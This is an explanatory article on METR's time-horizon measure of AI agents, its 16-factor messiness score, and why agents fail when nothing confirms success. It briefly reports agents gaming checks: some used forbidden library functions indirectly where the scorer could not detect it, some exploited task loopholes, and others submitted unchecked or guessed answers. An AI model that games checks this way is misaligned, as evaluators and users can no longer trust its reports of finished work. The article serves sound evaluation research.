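# Why AI agents succeed less often on messy tasks without clear success signals

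## What does a time horizon measure, and what makes a task messy?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, working towards a goal by reading files, running commands, writing code, checking the results and trying again. Researchers usually measure agents on tasks that have a definite end and that a program can score. Much of the work people do for a living has neither property. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks the abilities of new models, is published by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It describes METR's own tasks as much "cleaner" than real economically valuable labour. METR's researchers have found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that measured performance drops substantially when people, rather than a program, judge the whole piece of work. The size and causes of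 these gaps affect what to expect from an agent with a continuing responsibility, where there is no final check of whether the work succeeded.

### From tasks to a number

METR's central measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the measure because human working time gives a common scale for comparing a weak model from 2019 with a strong one from 2025, while ordinary benchmarks saturate quickly and lack such a scale.

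The 170 tasks came from three suites. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take a person between one minute and 30 hours. Seven more came from RE-Bench and are problems in machine-learning research engineering, each with eight hours of human time. The other 66 are Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps that take one to 30 seconds. METR wrote them because the other suites have almost no tasks short enough to measure models from before 2023. In a task that takes a person three seconds, the agent picks the shell script out of four file names. In a nine-minute task, it has to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, it has to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from example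 files. In one of the eight-hour tasks, it has to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30, by writing custom code for a graphics processor, without breaking any of the tool's functions.

METR timed skilled people on the tasks, in more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Contractors with about five years' experience on average did the longer tasks, in the same environment as the agents and with bonuses for success and speed. METR staff did the SWAA steps. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Researchers had to estimate the length of 21 HCAST tasks. The RE-Bench tasks each count as eight hours because everyone who attempted them had that long.

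A task's length here means how long it takes an outsider. In a side experiment, Kwa and colleagues took five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and gave them to contractors and to the maintainers who look after the code. The contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents did about as well on these issues as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Five issues is a very small sample, but the result fits METR's advice to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer, rather than someone who already knows the project, could finish in two hours.

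To test an agent, METR combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and runs it in a loop. Staff first try the combination on a small development set to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then do six independent runs on each task in the main set, limiting the time and the amount of text the model may process, and check suspicious runs for cheating, which can distort the estimate. A program scores each run, and METR converts the score to pass or fail. If the score is continuous, such as the running time of an optimised program, a run passes when it reaches a threshold that represents human performance. For HCAST tasks, this is the target the contractors were aiming at; for RE-Bench tasks, it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

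The last step is a logistic regression, a standard way to relate a yes-or-no outcome to a quantity:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the task's length, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. METR gets t from the human timing and fits h and β to each agent's record of passes and failures.

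If an imaginary agent has h = 120 minutes and β = 1, then on a 120-minute task log h − log t is zero, and p = σ(0) = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The same holds for any β, since β only multiplies the zero, which is why h is called the "50% horizon". On a 30-minute task the difference is log 4, about 1.39 in natural logarithms, and p = 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8. On a 480-minute task the difference is −1.39 and p = 0.2. This agent therefore has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of half an hour. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real agents, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between roughly 0.8 and 1.

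Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so h is not the time an agent spends working. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent performs as well as a person who has eight hours. When Kwa and colleagues ran the same calculation on their human contractors, the humans' horizon was about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers think this figure is artificially low, because the payment scheme rewarded contractors for guessing quickly or giving up and moving on.

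Tasks of the same length differ a great deal in how hard they are for an agent, so a two-hour time horizon does not mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Messiness is one possible reason for these differences.

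Any test of that idea has to control for task length, and the control is only as accurate as the curve that relates length to difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve instead of METR's straight line in log time. Difficulty for AI was nearly flat across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes and close to METR's line elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On a task in the 2-to-30-minute range, an agent can do better or worse than METR's line predicts merely because the line has the wrong shape there.

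### The latest horizons

The original time horizon estimates ran from two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025), doubling about every seven months. METR's first published estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January 2026 note for METR, a lead author on the original paper asked readers to take that interval seriously and admitted having no idea whether the "true" value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. All these figures are for software and research tasks. According to the note, horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen.

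The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction under a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people, and rose by 28 to 47% when the analysis included failed human attempts. This is one pseudonymous author's re-analysis, but Kwa and colleagues had already written that they trusted the slope more than the horizon of any particular model. The slope could still be biased if METR had stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test.

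METR's task suite has too few long tasks to measure the strongest agents precisely. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the original tasks mostly took contractors eight hours or less. METR (2026) had by then released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, with more tasks, and most of its new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. Even so, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the tracker on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, and for the strongest agents the suite has very few longer ones. A horizon above 16 hours from this suite is evidence that the agent can do long tasks of this type, but the exact number means little.

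METR has since begun to extend the range. Its next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November 2026. The rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The article also reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding.

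### Five differences from real work

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones. The 56-minute data-conversion task, for example, contrasts with the job of an engineer who has to move a company's customer records to a new system during working hours.

Code in the task environment automatically scores the data-conversion task. Such code can only score answers in a format that its author foresaw, so automatically scored tasks tend to be less open-ended and require fewer sensible value judgements. No program can measure whether the engineer's colleagues will find the new system usable. METR's tasks also involve no other agents, whereas the engineer has to coordinate with a team that is changing the same software, and people in some other jobs have to predict what competitors will do.

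Few HCAST tasks and no SWAA tasks in METR's suites depend heavily on using a scarce resource efficiently, whereas the engineer may have a two-hour maintenance window and a fixed budget. Few of the tasks punish a single mistake as severely as deleting the only copy of the customer records would. METR left punishing tasks out partly because successful human attempts would have been more expensive to collect. The exception is that an agent can spoil an HCAST run by submitting its answer too early. METR's environments are also mostly static and stay as they are until the agent acts, while customers keep changing their addresses as the engineer moves their records.

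The researchers call tasks with complications like these "messy." They turned these five differences and some others into a list of 16 factors, and a task's messiness score is the number of factors present. Messiness is separate from length. The eight-hour job of speeding up the trading tool is long but fairly clean, because the target is explicit and a program can measure it. A ten-minute phone call to calm an angry client while a colleague is changing the same client's account is short but messy.

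The list is limited because a program scores every task in METR's suites. Comparing those tasks therefore cannot show what happens when there is no automatic scoring. Researchers have to study that another way, such as by having people judge the agents' work.

### Three kinds of success signal

A success signal is information about whether the work has succeeded. The agent may have one while it works. In the data-conversion task, it can run its script on the example files and see whether the output matches. The company that develops the model may have one during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The evaluator needs a signal after the run to decide whether the agent passed.

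The agent, the trainer and the evaluator can all get their success signal from one set of tests, but any of the three signals can be missing while the others are present. In one of the HCAST task families, the agent looks up a simple fact on Wikipedia. METR's program can check the answer, and a trainer could use the same program to reward a model, but nothing confirms the answer to the agent before it submits. The training signal is missing for private tasks. METR keeps most of its HCAST tasks out of public view so that models are less likely to train on them, but an agent can still test its work on such a task and METR can still score it. The evaluator's signal is missing when an agent has trained on thousands of similar exercises and the existing tests pass, but nobody checks whether the change did what the requester needed.

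An evaluator's signal can come from a person rather than a program. In the experiment with METR's own repository, maintainers scored each solution by hand, from 0 (needs a fundamental rewrite) to 1 (acceptable as is). In the November 2026 update, as Newsroom America reports, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Human judgments like these take time, which makes them awkward for training. According to the same report, reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as with the choice of a new research direction.

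An agent might fail at a messy task because it cannot tell how well it is doing, because its training never covered that kind of work, or because a human judge notices faults that a program would have missed. With automatically scored benchmarks, it is hard to tell which of these explains a gap between clean and messy tasks. The January note for METR points out that anything a program can grade can also serve as a training environment, and that AI companies train their models extensively on such environments. To build gradable tasks that do not overestimate real-world performance at all, an evaluator would have to make more realistic environments than the companies do, which the note describes as hard.

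An ongoing role, or continuing responsibility for something, also lacks an endpoint. Someone who keeps a company's website running may get plenty of signals, such as an alarm stopping, a customer writing in or a manager complaining, but none of them marks the work as finished and ready to score. METR's formula then can't be applied, because t is the time a person needs to complete the task and p is the probability that the agent completes it. Dividing the role into separate tasks only partly solves the problem. METR counts a thousand independent one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, but the pieces of a role are rarely so independent, since a shortcut in March can cause an outage in June. Even for projects that do end, according to the January note, there was no right answer to what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean three years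 of work with a manager's normal feedback or the entire job done alone, and METR had no tasks at the time with repeated exchanges between an agent and a person that could settle which.

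## How much does success fall as tasks get messier?

While reading transcripts of agents' runs, Kwa and colleagues at METR noticed that agents struggled when they had no clear feedback or had to look for information. METR then rated its tasks for messiness and found that, for each extra point, agents' success rate was about eight percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. This result comes from models released up to early 2025 and from tasks that are less messy than ordinary work usually is.

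### Sixteen yes-or-no questions

Two of METR's internal contractors and one researcher rated the 97 HCAST tasks and the seven RE-Bench tasks, but not the SWAA tasks, which last only seconds. For each task, they recorded which of 16 factors were present. METR chose factors that it expected both to make real work systematically harder than the tasks in the suite and to affect how well agents perform.

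| Theme | METR's factor | The answer is yes if |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what counts as success | No provided verification mechanisms | The agent has no ready-made way to check its answer during the run |
| | Not purely automatic scoring | A program does not settle everything about the score |
| | Non-explicit scoring description | Hidden scoring criteria leave the agent unsure what to aim for |
| | Implicit generalizability required | Work could meet the stated conditions and still be useless for its purpose, and the scoring checks for this |
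| Costly mistakes | Resource limited | Success depends on something that can run out |
| | Not easily resettable | The agent can't easily get back to the starting state |
| | Irreversible mistake availability | A weaker professional could easily make an early mistake that permanently lowers the score |
| | Suboptimal behaviour exploited | An opponent takes advantage of the agent's weaknesses |
| A changing situation | Dynamic environment | The surroundings change even if the agent does nothing |
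| | Real-time coordination | The agent has to work with others, or manage several processes at once, in real time |
| | Difficult counterfactuals | It is hard to tell whether the agent's own actions caused an effect |
| Where the task comes from and what it demands | Real-life source | The task is, or represents, a real piece of work that nobody has deliberately simplified |
| | Novel situation | Much of the difficulty comes from an unusual constraint or property |
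| | Information seeking required | The agent has to find out things it could not have known beforehand |
| | Self-modification required | The agent has to change part of itself or build itself a new tool |
| | Self-improvement required | The agent has to make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks |

Several of these have narrower definitions than their names suggest. A dynamic environment, for example, has to change in ways that matter to success during at least a significant part of the task. A website whose traffic rises and falls while the agent is repairing it would qualify, unlike a folder of files that changes only when someone edits it.

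A task is "resource limited" if the agent needs something that it can use only once and cannot easily replenish. Managing that resource well must also matter more to the outcome than managing time, text and cost, which are limited in every run. METR's examples are a limited number of queries to a program that checks answers, and a permanent count of guesses that lowers the score.

"No provided verification mechanisms" means the task doesn't provide a way for the agent to check its answer or score partway through, so checking, where possible, takes non-trivial work. For instance, a programmer without a test suite can write one, but has to think of what to test.

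"Not purely automatic scoring" describes the evaluator's success signal, not the agent's. METR's wording of the conditions is unclear, but in its example, the factor is present when the instructions forbid the agent to reverse-engineer something and the scoring program doesn't check whether it obeyed. One RE-Bench task appears to fit. The agent must build a language model without using certain functions from a standard machine-learning library, but some agents used them indirectly, in ways the scoring program could not detect.

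None of the 16 factors covers whether a developer could have rewarded a model during training for succeeding at this kind of work.

Some of the ratings depend so heavily on judgement that two careful raters could easily disagree. For "irreversible mistake availability," for example, raters had to imagine a person at the 20th percentile among people with a background in the field, then decide whether that person had more than a 20% chance of making a permanently damaging mistake in the first half of the work.

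Every factor counts equally in the messiness score, so having no way to check an answer adds one point, and so does competing against an opponent. Severity doesn't affect the score either, so a task gets the same point whether one mistake loses a few marks or ruins everything.

The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details. The engineer's job of moving a company's customer records to a new system would score at least 9 on a rough count. It is real work that is hard to reset, mistakes can be irreversible, and the records keep changing. The engineer has to coordinate with colleagues and satisfy partly unstated wishes, and has no ready-made check of the whole job. No program can score the result, which could meet the written specification and still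 be unusable.

### From a score to a slope

Messier tasks also tend to take longer, so directly comparing success rates on clean and messy tasks would mix the effect of messiness with the effect of length. METR therefore used the excess success rate, which is the observed success rate minus the rate that a logistic curve predicts from the task's length. If the curve predicts 60% for a task and agents succeed 45% of the time, the excess is −15 percentage points.

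Kwa and colleagues plotted this excess against the messiness score and fitted a straight line. For HCAST tasks, the slope was −0.081, so each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower.

This penalty is in addition to any effect messiness has by making tasks take people longer. If a complication doubles the time a person needs, METR records a longer task and the curve predicts a lower success rate. An agent that matches that prediction has an excess of zero. The slope is negative because agents did worse on messy tasks than even the longer human times would predict.

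The line had an R² of 0.251, so the messiness score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in excess success between tasks. That is a fairly strong relationship for a crude count, because much of the variation must be noise in the task lengths. METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length. If a task's true success rate is 50%, a threefold error in its length would shift the predicted rate to about 72% or 28%, assuming a typical slope for the logistic curve.

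Only some of the variation is noise, though. Kwa and colleagues divided each model's excess success rate by its predicted rate, and found that the results had an average correlation of 0.38 between models. A task that is surprisingly hard for one model tends to be surprisingly hard for others. Something other than length makes these tasks hard for AI models in general, and messiness is plausibly part of it.

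### What three extra points cost

If an agent succeeds 50% of the time at a task with a messiness score of 3, which is close to the average, the slope predicts that it would succeed about 26% of the time at a task with a score of 6 that takes a skilled person equally long. That is a fall of 3 × 8.1 = 24.3 percentage points.

Since METR usually reports time horizons rather than success rates, it helps to convert the fall into a change of horizon. METR did not make this conversion, and the arithmetic is only illustrative. It needs a value for β, the steepness in METR's formula, which gives the 80% horizon as

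h₈₀ = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Setting h₈₀ = h/5, the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues found, gives β = ln 4 / ln 5 ≈ 0.86.

On the cleaner task, the agent succeeds half the time, so its horizon h equals the task's length. Let h′ be the horizon that would produce a success rate of 25.7% on a task of that same length. Then

ln(h′/h) = ln(0.257/0.743) / 0.86 ≈ −1.23

and h′ is about h/3.4. An agent with a two-hour horizon on tasks of average messiness would perform on the messier ones as if its horizon were 35 minutes. At the original rate of one doubling every seven months, a factor of 3.4 is worth about a year of progress.

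The factor depends on the assumed β. It is 2.9 if the 80% horizon is four times shorter than the 50% horizon, and 3.9 if it is six times shorter. The March 2026 post gives a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.6, a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and implies an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, so the same fall in success would correspond to a horizon about six times shorter. METR explains that occasional failures on very easy tasks make its fitted curves too shallow. On a shallower curve, any given fall in success corresponds to a larger change in horizon, so the larger factor doesn't mean that messiness hurts newer models more.

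Kwa and colleagues define the excess success rate in two ways. The caption of their messiness chart defines it as a simple difference, as above, but elsewhere they divide that difference by the predicted rate. If the slope of −0.081 uses the second definition, three extra messiness points would take the agent from 50% to about 38%, and the horizon would be only 1.8 times shorter. The first definition, which gives the larger effect, is the more natural reading because it appears in the caption of the chart that shows the regression.

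In either case, a straight line is only a rough guide, because a task with a predicted success rate of 10% can't lose 24 points. If three points of messiness always made the horizon 3.4 times shorter, a success rate of 90% would fall to about 76%, and one of 10% to about 4%. The loss is largest for tasks of medium difficulty. Kwa and colleagues describe their slope as a linear approximation, meant to give an intuitive idea of the size of the effect.

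### Does messiness cause the fall?

The regression shows that agents did worse on tasks with more of these factors, but not why. One reason for caution is that METR chose factors it thought were relevant to models' performance and expected to make tasks harder, leaving out complications that might help an agent or make no difference. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their list is "at least somewhat adversarially selected against current models." If METR's staff chose these factors because they had seen agents fail at these same tasks, the score would partly describe failures they already knew about.

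The researchers expect this selection to exaggerate the negative relationship. They also expect the messiness score to be less useful for correcting predictions about much older or newer models. The slope therefore depends on the weaknesses of models from a particular period.

Messier tasks also tend to be longer, which makes the effects of messiness and length hard to separate. Few short tasks had high messiness scores, so there were few chances to compare a short, messy task with a short, clean one. The result relies on the logistic curve to remove the effect of length, and a curve with the wrong shape could leave some of it behind. Fithian found that the curve fits poorly between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty for AI hardly changes with length. This error probably makes the messiness effect look smaller than it is. Within that range, the curve predicts a decline in success that doesn't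 happen, so the longer tasks, which are usually messier, look better than expected.

Other studies of task length also have trouble separating length from other sources of difficulty. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested eight models on 120 tasks from six families and measured length by the number of actions in a reference solution. Success fell as tasks got longer, but the researchers caution that this doesn't prove that length causes failure, because longer tasks may also require more searching, more changes to the environment or stricter safety constraints. Likewise, some of the effect METR attributes to length may be due to complications that come with longer work, and some of the effect it attributes to messiness may be due to length.

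The way METR times people could also inflate the slope. METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts only, and just 286 of 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. A complication that slows people down increases the recorded length, but one that makes them fail mostly doesn't affect it. Suppose one careless early step ruins the result, and half of the people make that mistake. Their attempts aren't counted, and the lucky or careful people who avoid it may finish quickly. The task then looks short, and an agent that makes the same mistake seems to do worse than the length predicts. Kwa and colleagues note that using only successful attempts makes tasks look shorter, especially if success depends on guessing, but they don't estimate how much this affects the messiness result. Some of the penalty may come from complications that make both people and agents fail.

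Agents may also do better on clean tasks partly because they have memorised solutions. Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, a critical essay in Transformer, points out that about a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which AI models have probably seen in training. This could explain part of the gap if the tasks with public solutions are cleaner than the others. Witkin gives no evidence that they are, so the size of any bias is unknown.

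### What the slope leaves out

The slope describes only the total score. Kwa and colleagues do not report the effect of any single factor, so their analysis can't show whether a changing environment lowers success more than a scarce resource does, or whether some factors don't lower it. Two tasks with a score of 4 may have no factors in common. The eight-point penalty is an average over the combinations of factors in METR's suite.

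Separating the effects of the factors would take much more data. The 97 HCAST tasks belong to 46 families of similar tasks, and an agent that does well on one task in a family tends to do well on the others, so the tasks provide less independent evidence than 97 unrelated tasks would. Several factors also seem likely to occur together, such as "not easily resettable" and "irreversible mistake availability". In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) acknowledges that it collected enough data to establish the main result but not enough for some secondary and subset analyses.

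The slope doesn't show whether agents fail because they lack clear success signals. Only four of the 16 factors directly concern how the agent or the evaluator can tell whether the work has succeeded. Those four may cause most of the decline, but the slope would look the same if irreversible mistakes and unfamiliar situations caused most of it.

The study provides even less evidence about work that no program can score. Since code scores all of METR's tasks, the factor "not purely automatic scoring" can apply only weakly, such as when a task has a rule that the code doesn't enforce. METR has since occasionally compared automatic with manual scoring. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, METR wrote that the model's time horizon "broadly matched" its results on manually scored tasks. This mildly supports using the horizon as a general measure of ability,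 but it is a brief overall judgement about one model and provides little evidence about the size of any penalty.

Witkin reads METR's chart as showing that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks. He argues that this should have been METR's main result, since the messier tasks are more realistic. But the 30% figure doesn't isolate the effect of messiness, because the messier half also contains more of the long tasks. Kwa and colleagues report that success rates on messy tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025, so those rates must have ended at 40% or higher.

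A messier task is also not necessarily more realistic. Only one of the 16 factors measures whether a task represents real work, and some of the others, such as having to improve oneself permanently, are not typical of a software engineer's work. Witkin still has a good point about the headline numbers, because a published time horizon describes an agent's performance on tasks with about three of these complications, and many real jobs have more. The horizon also depends on which tasks METR has at each length. METR says that its tasks vary in messiness, among other ways, and that this mix of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

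### The scrambled files

A better way to test whether messiness causes failure is to make one task messier and compare how the agent does on the two versions. Kwa and colleagues tried this once, and the agent did better on the messier version.

The researchers used an HCAST task in which the agent has to find information in nested folders of documents. The original question was, "According to the AR report, how many tasks did the best-performing agent complete?" For the messier version, they replaced the folder names with random numbers and gave the files meaningless names such as "final" and "my_file". They also removed the mention of the AR report and told the agent only that the answer was somewhere in the folder of resources.

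| Version | Success rate of o1 | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34% | 24 minutes |
| Scrambled | 50% | 53 minutes |

The agent, which used OpenAI's o1 model, did worse on the original because of a misleading clue. It often searched the files for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and then guessed. Without a name to search for, it searched more generally and found the right document more often. People took more than twice as long without the names.

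The task lengths make this result even more surprising. With the o1 agent's horizon of about 39 minutes and the same β of 0.86 as before, its predicted success rate was about 60% on the original and 43% on the scrambled version. Its excess success rate rose from about −26 points to +7 points, whereas the messiness regression would predict a fall.

One experiment can't overturn the regression. The researchers did about a hundred runs across the two versions. If they divided the runs equally, the 16-point difference has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so it could be due to chance. They changed the question as well as the file names, and their explanation suggests the question made the difference. Scrambled names also don't clearly match any of the 16 factors, so the new version was messier in the everyday sense but may not have had a higher messiness score.

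Still, the experiment shows why it is hard to judge messiness by intuition. A label that helps a person can mislead an agent that takes it too literally. Kwa and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict how a given aspect of a task will affect agents, and that things that make people worse at a task may make agents better at it.

Tasks that seem easy for people can also be hard for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on long computer tasks. Of the tasks that its creators expected people to find hard, 76% were also hard for agents, but so were 44% of those they expected people to find easy. For example, a person can easily close a moving pop-up window, but an agent that sees only occasional screenshots can't do so reliably. The moving window is a simple dynamic environment, and the agent fails because of how it sees the screen. METR's tasks are mostly text-based, so a dynamic environment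 there may cause different problems or none.

### Newer models and a revised suite

METR has not repeated the messiness regression in its main time-horizon updates. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models but reported no new messiness scores. Its tracker still cites the original paper for the claim that agents do worse on messier tasks.

Repeating the analysis would be worthwhile partly because the tasks have changed. In the January update, METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and revised another 53. It generally removed or revised tasks because they had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that agents could easily exploit. Confusing instructions could have led raters to score a task as messier and also made agents fail for reasons that have little to do with the difficulty of real work. If such tasks contributed to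 the original slope, the slope should be smaller in the revised suite.

Some tasks that models used to find especially hard may also have become easier. Kwa and colleagues gave "symbolic regression" as an example of a task that was unusually hard for its length. The agent has to work out a hidden mathematical function while gathering information about it sparingly. According to METR, Claude Opus 4.5 never solved the second level of this task, while Claude Opus 4.6, which came out a few months later, solved it in 83% of runs. The task is public, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks. Both models failed every run of another public HCAST task. A jump on one task can't show that the overall penalty has changed, but it is a reason not to apply the 2025 slope to current models without new data.

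## Why do agents struggle when nothing confirms success?

People also do worse when they can't tell how well they are doing, but METR's messiness result already accounts for any extra time they take as a result. Agents may be poor at noticing errors that no test exposes, or at looking for information they lack. Developers may also have trained agents mostly on work that a program can check, which would make them look unusually good at checkable tasks.

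Most of the evidence for these explanations comes from transcripts of agents' runs and from comparisons between different tasks. A direct experiment would give agents the same task with and without a way to check their answers. METR's scrambled-files experiment compared two versions of one task, but it changed the file names and the question, not the feedback.

### Errors that nothing exposes

Suppose an agent has a probability p of getting a task right on each try, and keeps trying until a check accepts its answer. The check accepts every right answer, but also a fraction f of the wrong ones. The probability that the accepted answer is right is then

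p / (p + (1 − p)f)

because each try either ends with a right answer (probability p), ends with a wrong answer that slips through (probability (1 − p)f), or leads to another try.

An agent that gets the right answer on 30% of its attempts can retry until a check accepts its answer. If the check is perfect, the agent always succeeds eventually. If the check misses a fifth of wrong answers, the agent succeeds 68% of the time. With no check, the same agent submits its first answer and succeeds 30% of the time.

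Real agents gain less from checks than this, because they run out of time or money and because their attempts aren't independent. An agent that misreads a task is likely to misread it again, and any test it writes for itself will contain the same mistake. In one of METR's tasks, GPT-4o had to find the world's tallest building in 1972 but searched only among buildings completed that year. Its answer would have passed a test based on the same misreading.

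Kwa and colleagues report that without unit tests, answer-checking scripts or other easy ways to verify their work, all the models they tested often had difficulty telling whether their solutions were correct. Two of the hardest tasks for their length were "blackbox" and "symbolic regression". In both, the agent has to guess a hidden function, and each probe of the function is costly. An agent that knows only that the function gives 0 for 0 and 1 for 1 can't tell whether it is x or x². Trying 2 would distinguish them, but the agent has to decide whether another probe is worth the cost.

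These two tasks are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it, because they also require the agent to ration a scarce resource and form hypotheses about an unfamiliar system, and it could fail at either. Newer models can sometimes succeed even when feedback is hard to get. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, solves one level of symbolic regression in most runs.

METR's staff also read samples of failed runs by two agents and labeled each run with its main cause of failure. One agent used GPT-4 1106, OpenAI's November 2023 version of GPT-4, and the other used o1.

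| Cause of failure | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Premature abandonment | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

Premature abandonment, in which the agent stops partway and submits nonsense or an unchecked solution, accounts for half of o1's failures and about a quarter of GPT-4's. Repeated failed actions, such as rerunning a command despite getting the same error, almost disappeared with o1. The o1 agent apparently reacted much better than GPT-4 to errors the computer reported, but it still often submitted work without finding the unreported ones.

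However, these are shares of failures, and o1 failed less often. GPT-4 1106 failed about 70% of its HCAST runs and o1 about 46%. If the samples are typical of those failures, premature abandonment ended about 18% of all GPT-4 runs and 23% of o1 runs, while the share ended by repeated failed actions fell from 27% to 3%. On this rough calculation, abandonment became only slightly more common, and its share of failures doubled mainly because repeated failed actions became rare. With samples this small, even the doubling is barely outside the margin of error. Kwa and colleagues add that o1's failures came from harder tasks and might reflect quirks of that model.

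The counts also don't show whether the agent could have checked its work. The "premature abandonment" category includes both agents that ignore a test suite and agents that don't have one, although the first kind needs to use the tests it has and the second may need an environment that provides them. METR's categories therefore can't show how many of the 16 failures a success signal would have prevented.

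### Information the agent doesn't look for

The same transcripts contain many cases where an agent could have looked something up but didn't. According to Kwa and colleagues, models tend to assume they already know how to do a task and reconsider only after they fail.

In one task, the agent had to experiment with an API, an interface through which programs send each other requests. The instructions mentioned a local file documenting it, but even agents that eventually succeeded usually began by guessing request addresses and read the file only when they got an error. In a cybersecurity exercise, agents had to open a file whose text encoding they didn't know. They tried one encoding after another, and the researchers never saw an agent run the standard command that would have identified the right one.

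Both guesses were fairly harmless because the computer returned an error. If agents look for information only after an error, that habit does more damage when a wrong guess produces a plausible result. The o1 agent that searched for "AR report" found nothing, guessed an answer and submitted it. So a lack of feedback may hurt agents partly because they are less likely to look for information without it. This is an inference from a few examples, but it would explain why Kwa and colleagues saw agents struggle both when feedback was unclear and when they had to seek information.

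One of the five issues from METR's own code repository shows how important background knowledge can be. It required adding simple comments to ten Python files. A maintainer finished in five minutes and a contractor took 93, but no model completed it in about 30 runs. The contractors often didn't know the project's tools. The models did, but seemed to struggle with the wider context of a real codebase. The experiment didn't test whether a model would have succeeded with a better description of that context.

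It is hard to tell from the transcripts how common these habits are. METR's contractors wanted to find out what had changed in newer models, so they read runs from groups of tasks on which those models had improved a lot. Their examples therefore aren't a representative sample of failures, and they come from models that are now well over a year old.

### Training on work that a program can check

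Agents may also do well on checkable tasks because of how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards strengthens whatever behavior helps a model pass an automated check. If the check tests only whether a function returns the right output, clear and unreadable code earn the same reward.

Some of what a model learns this way, such as recovering from errors, should help with almost any task. Other skills may help only with tasks like those in training. The larger the share of these narrower skills, the more an automatically scored benchmark will overestimate the model's performance on other work. METR's January note made this argument. Kwa and colleagues suggest that such training could explain why horizons may have grown faster since 2024. They think this might have been a one-time boost, though they expect such training to speed up the trend overall.

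*How to game the METR plot*, an essay critical of how people use the time horizon chart, adds that the topics of METR's tasks are public. A developer could therefore raise its models' horizons by training on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to. The essay doesn't measure how much any developer has gained this way.

This explanation makes different predictions from the first two. If success depends on familiarity from training, an agent should do well on a familiar type of task even without feedback during the run, and badly on an unfamiliar type even with plentiful feedback. If success depends on feedback during the run, the results should be the other way round.

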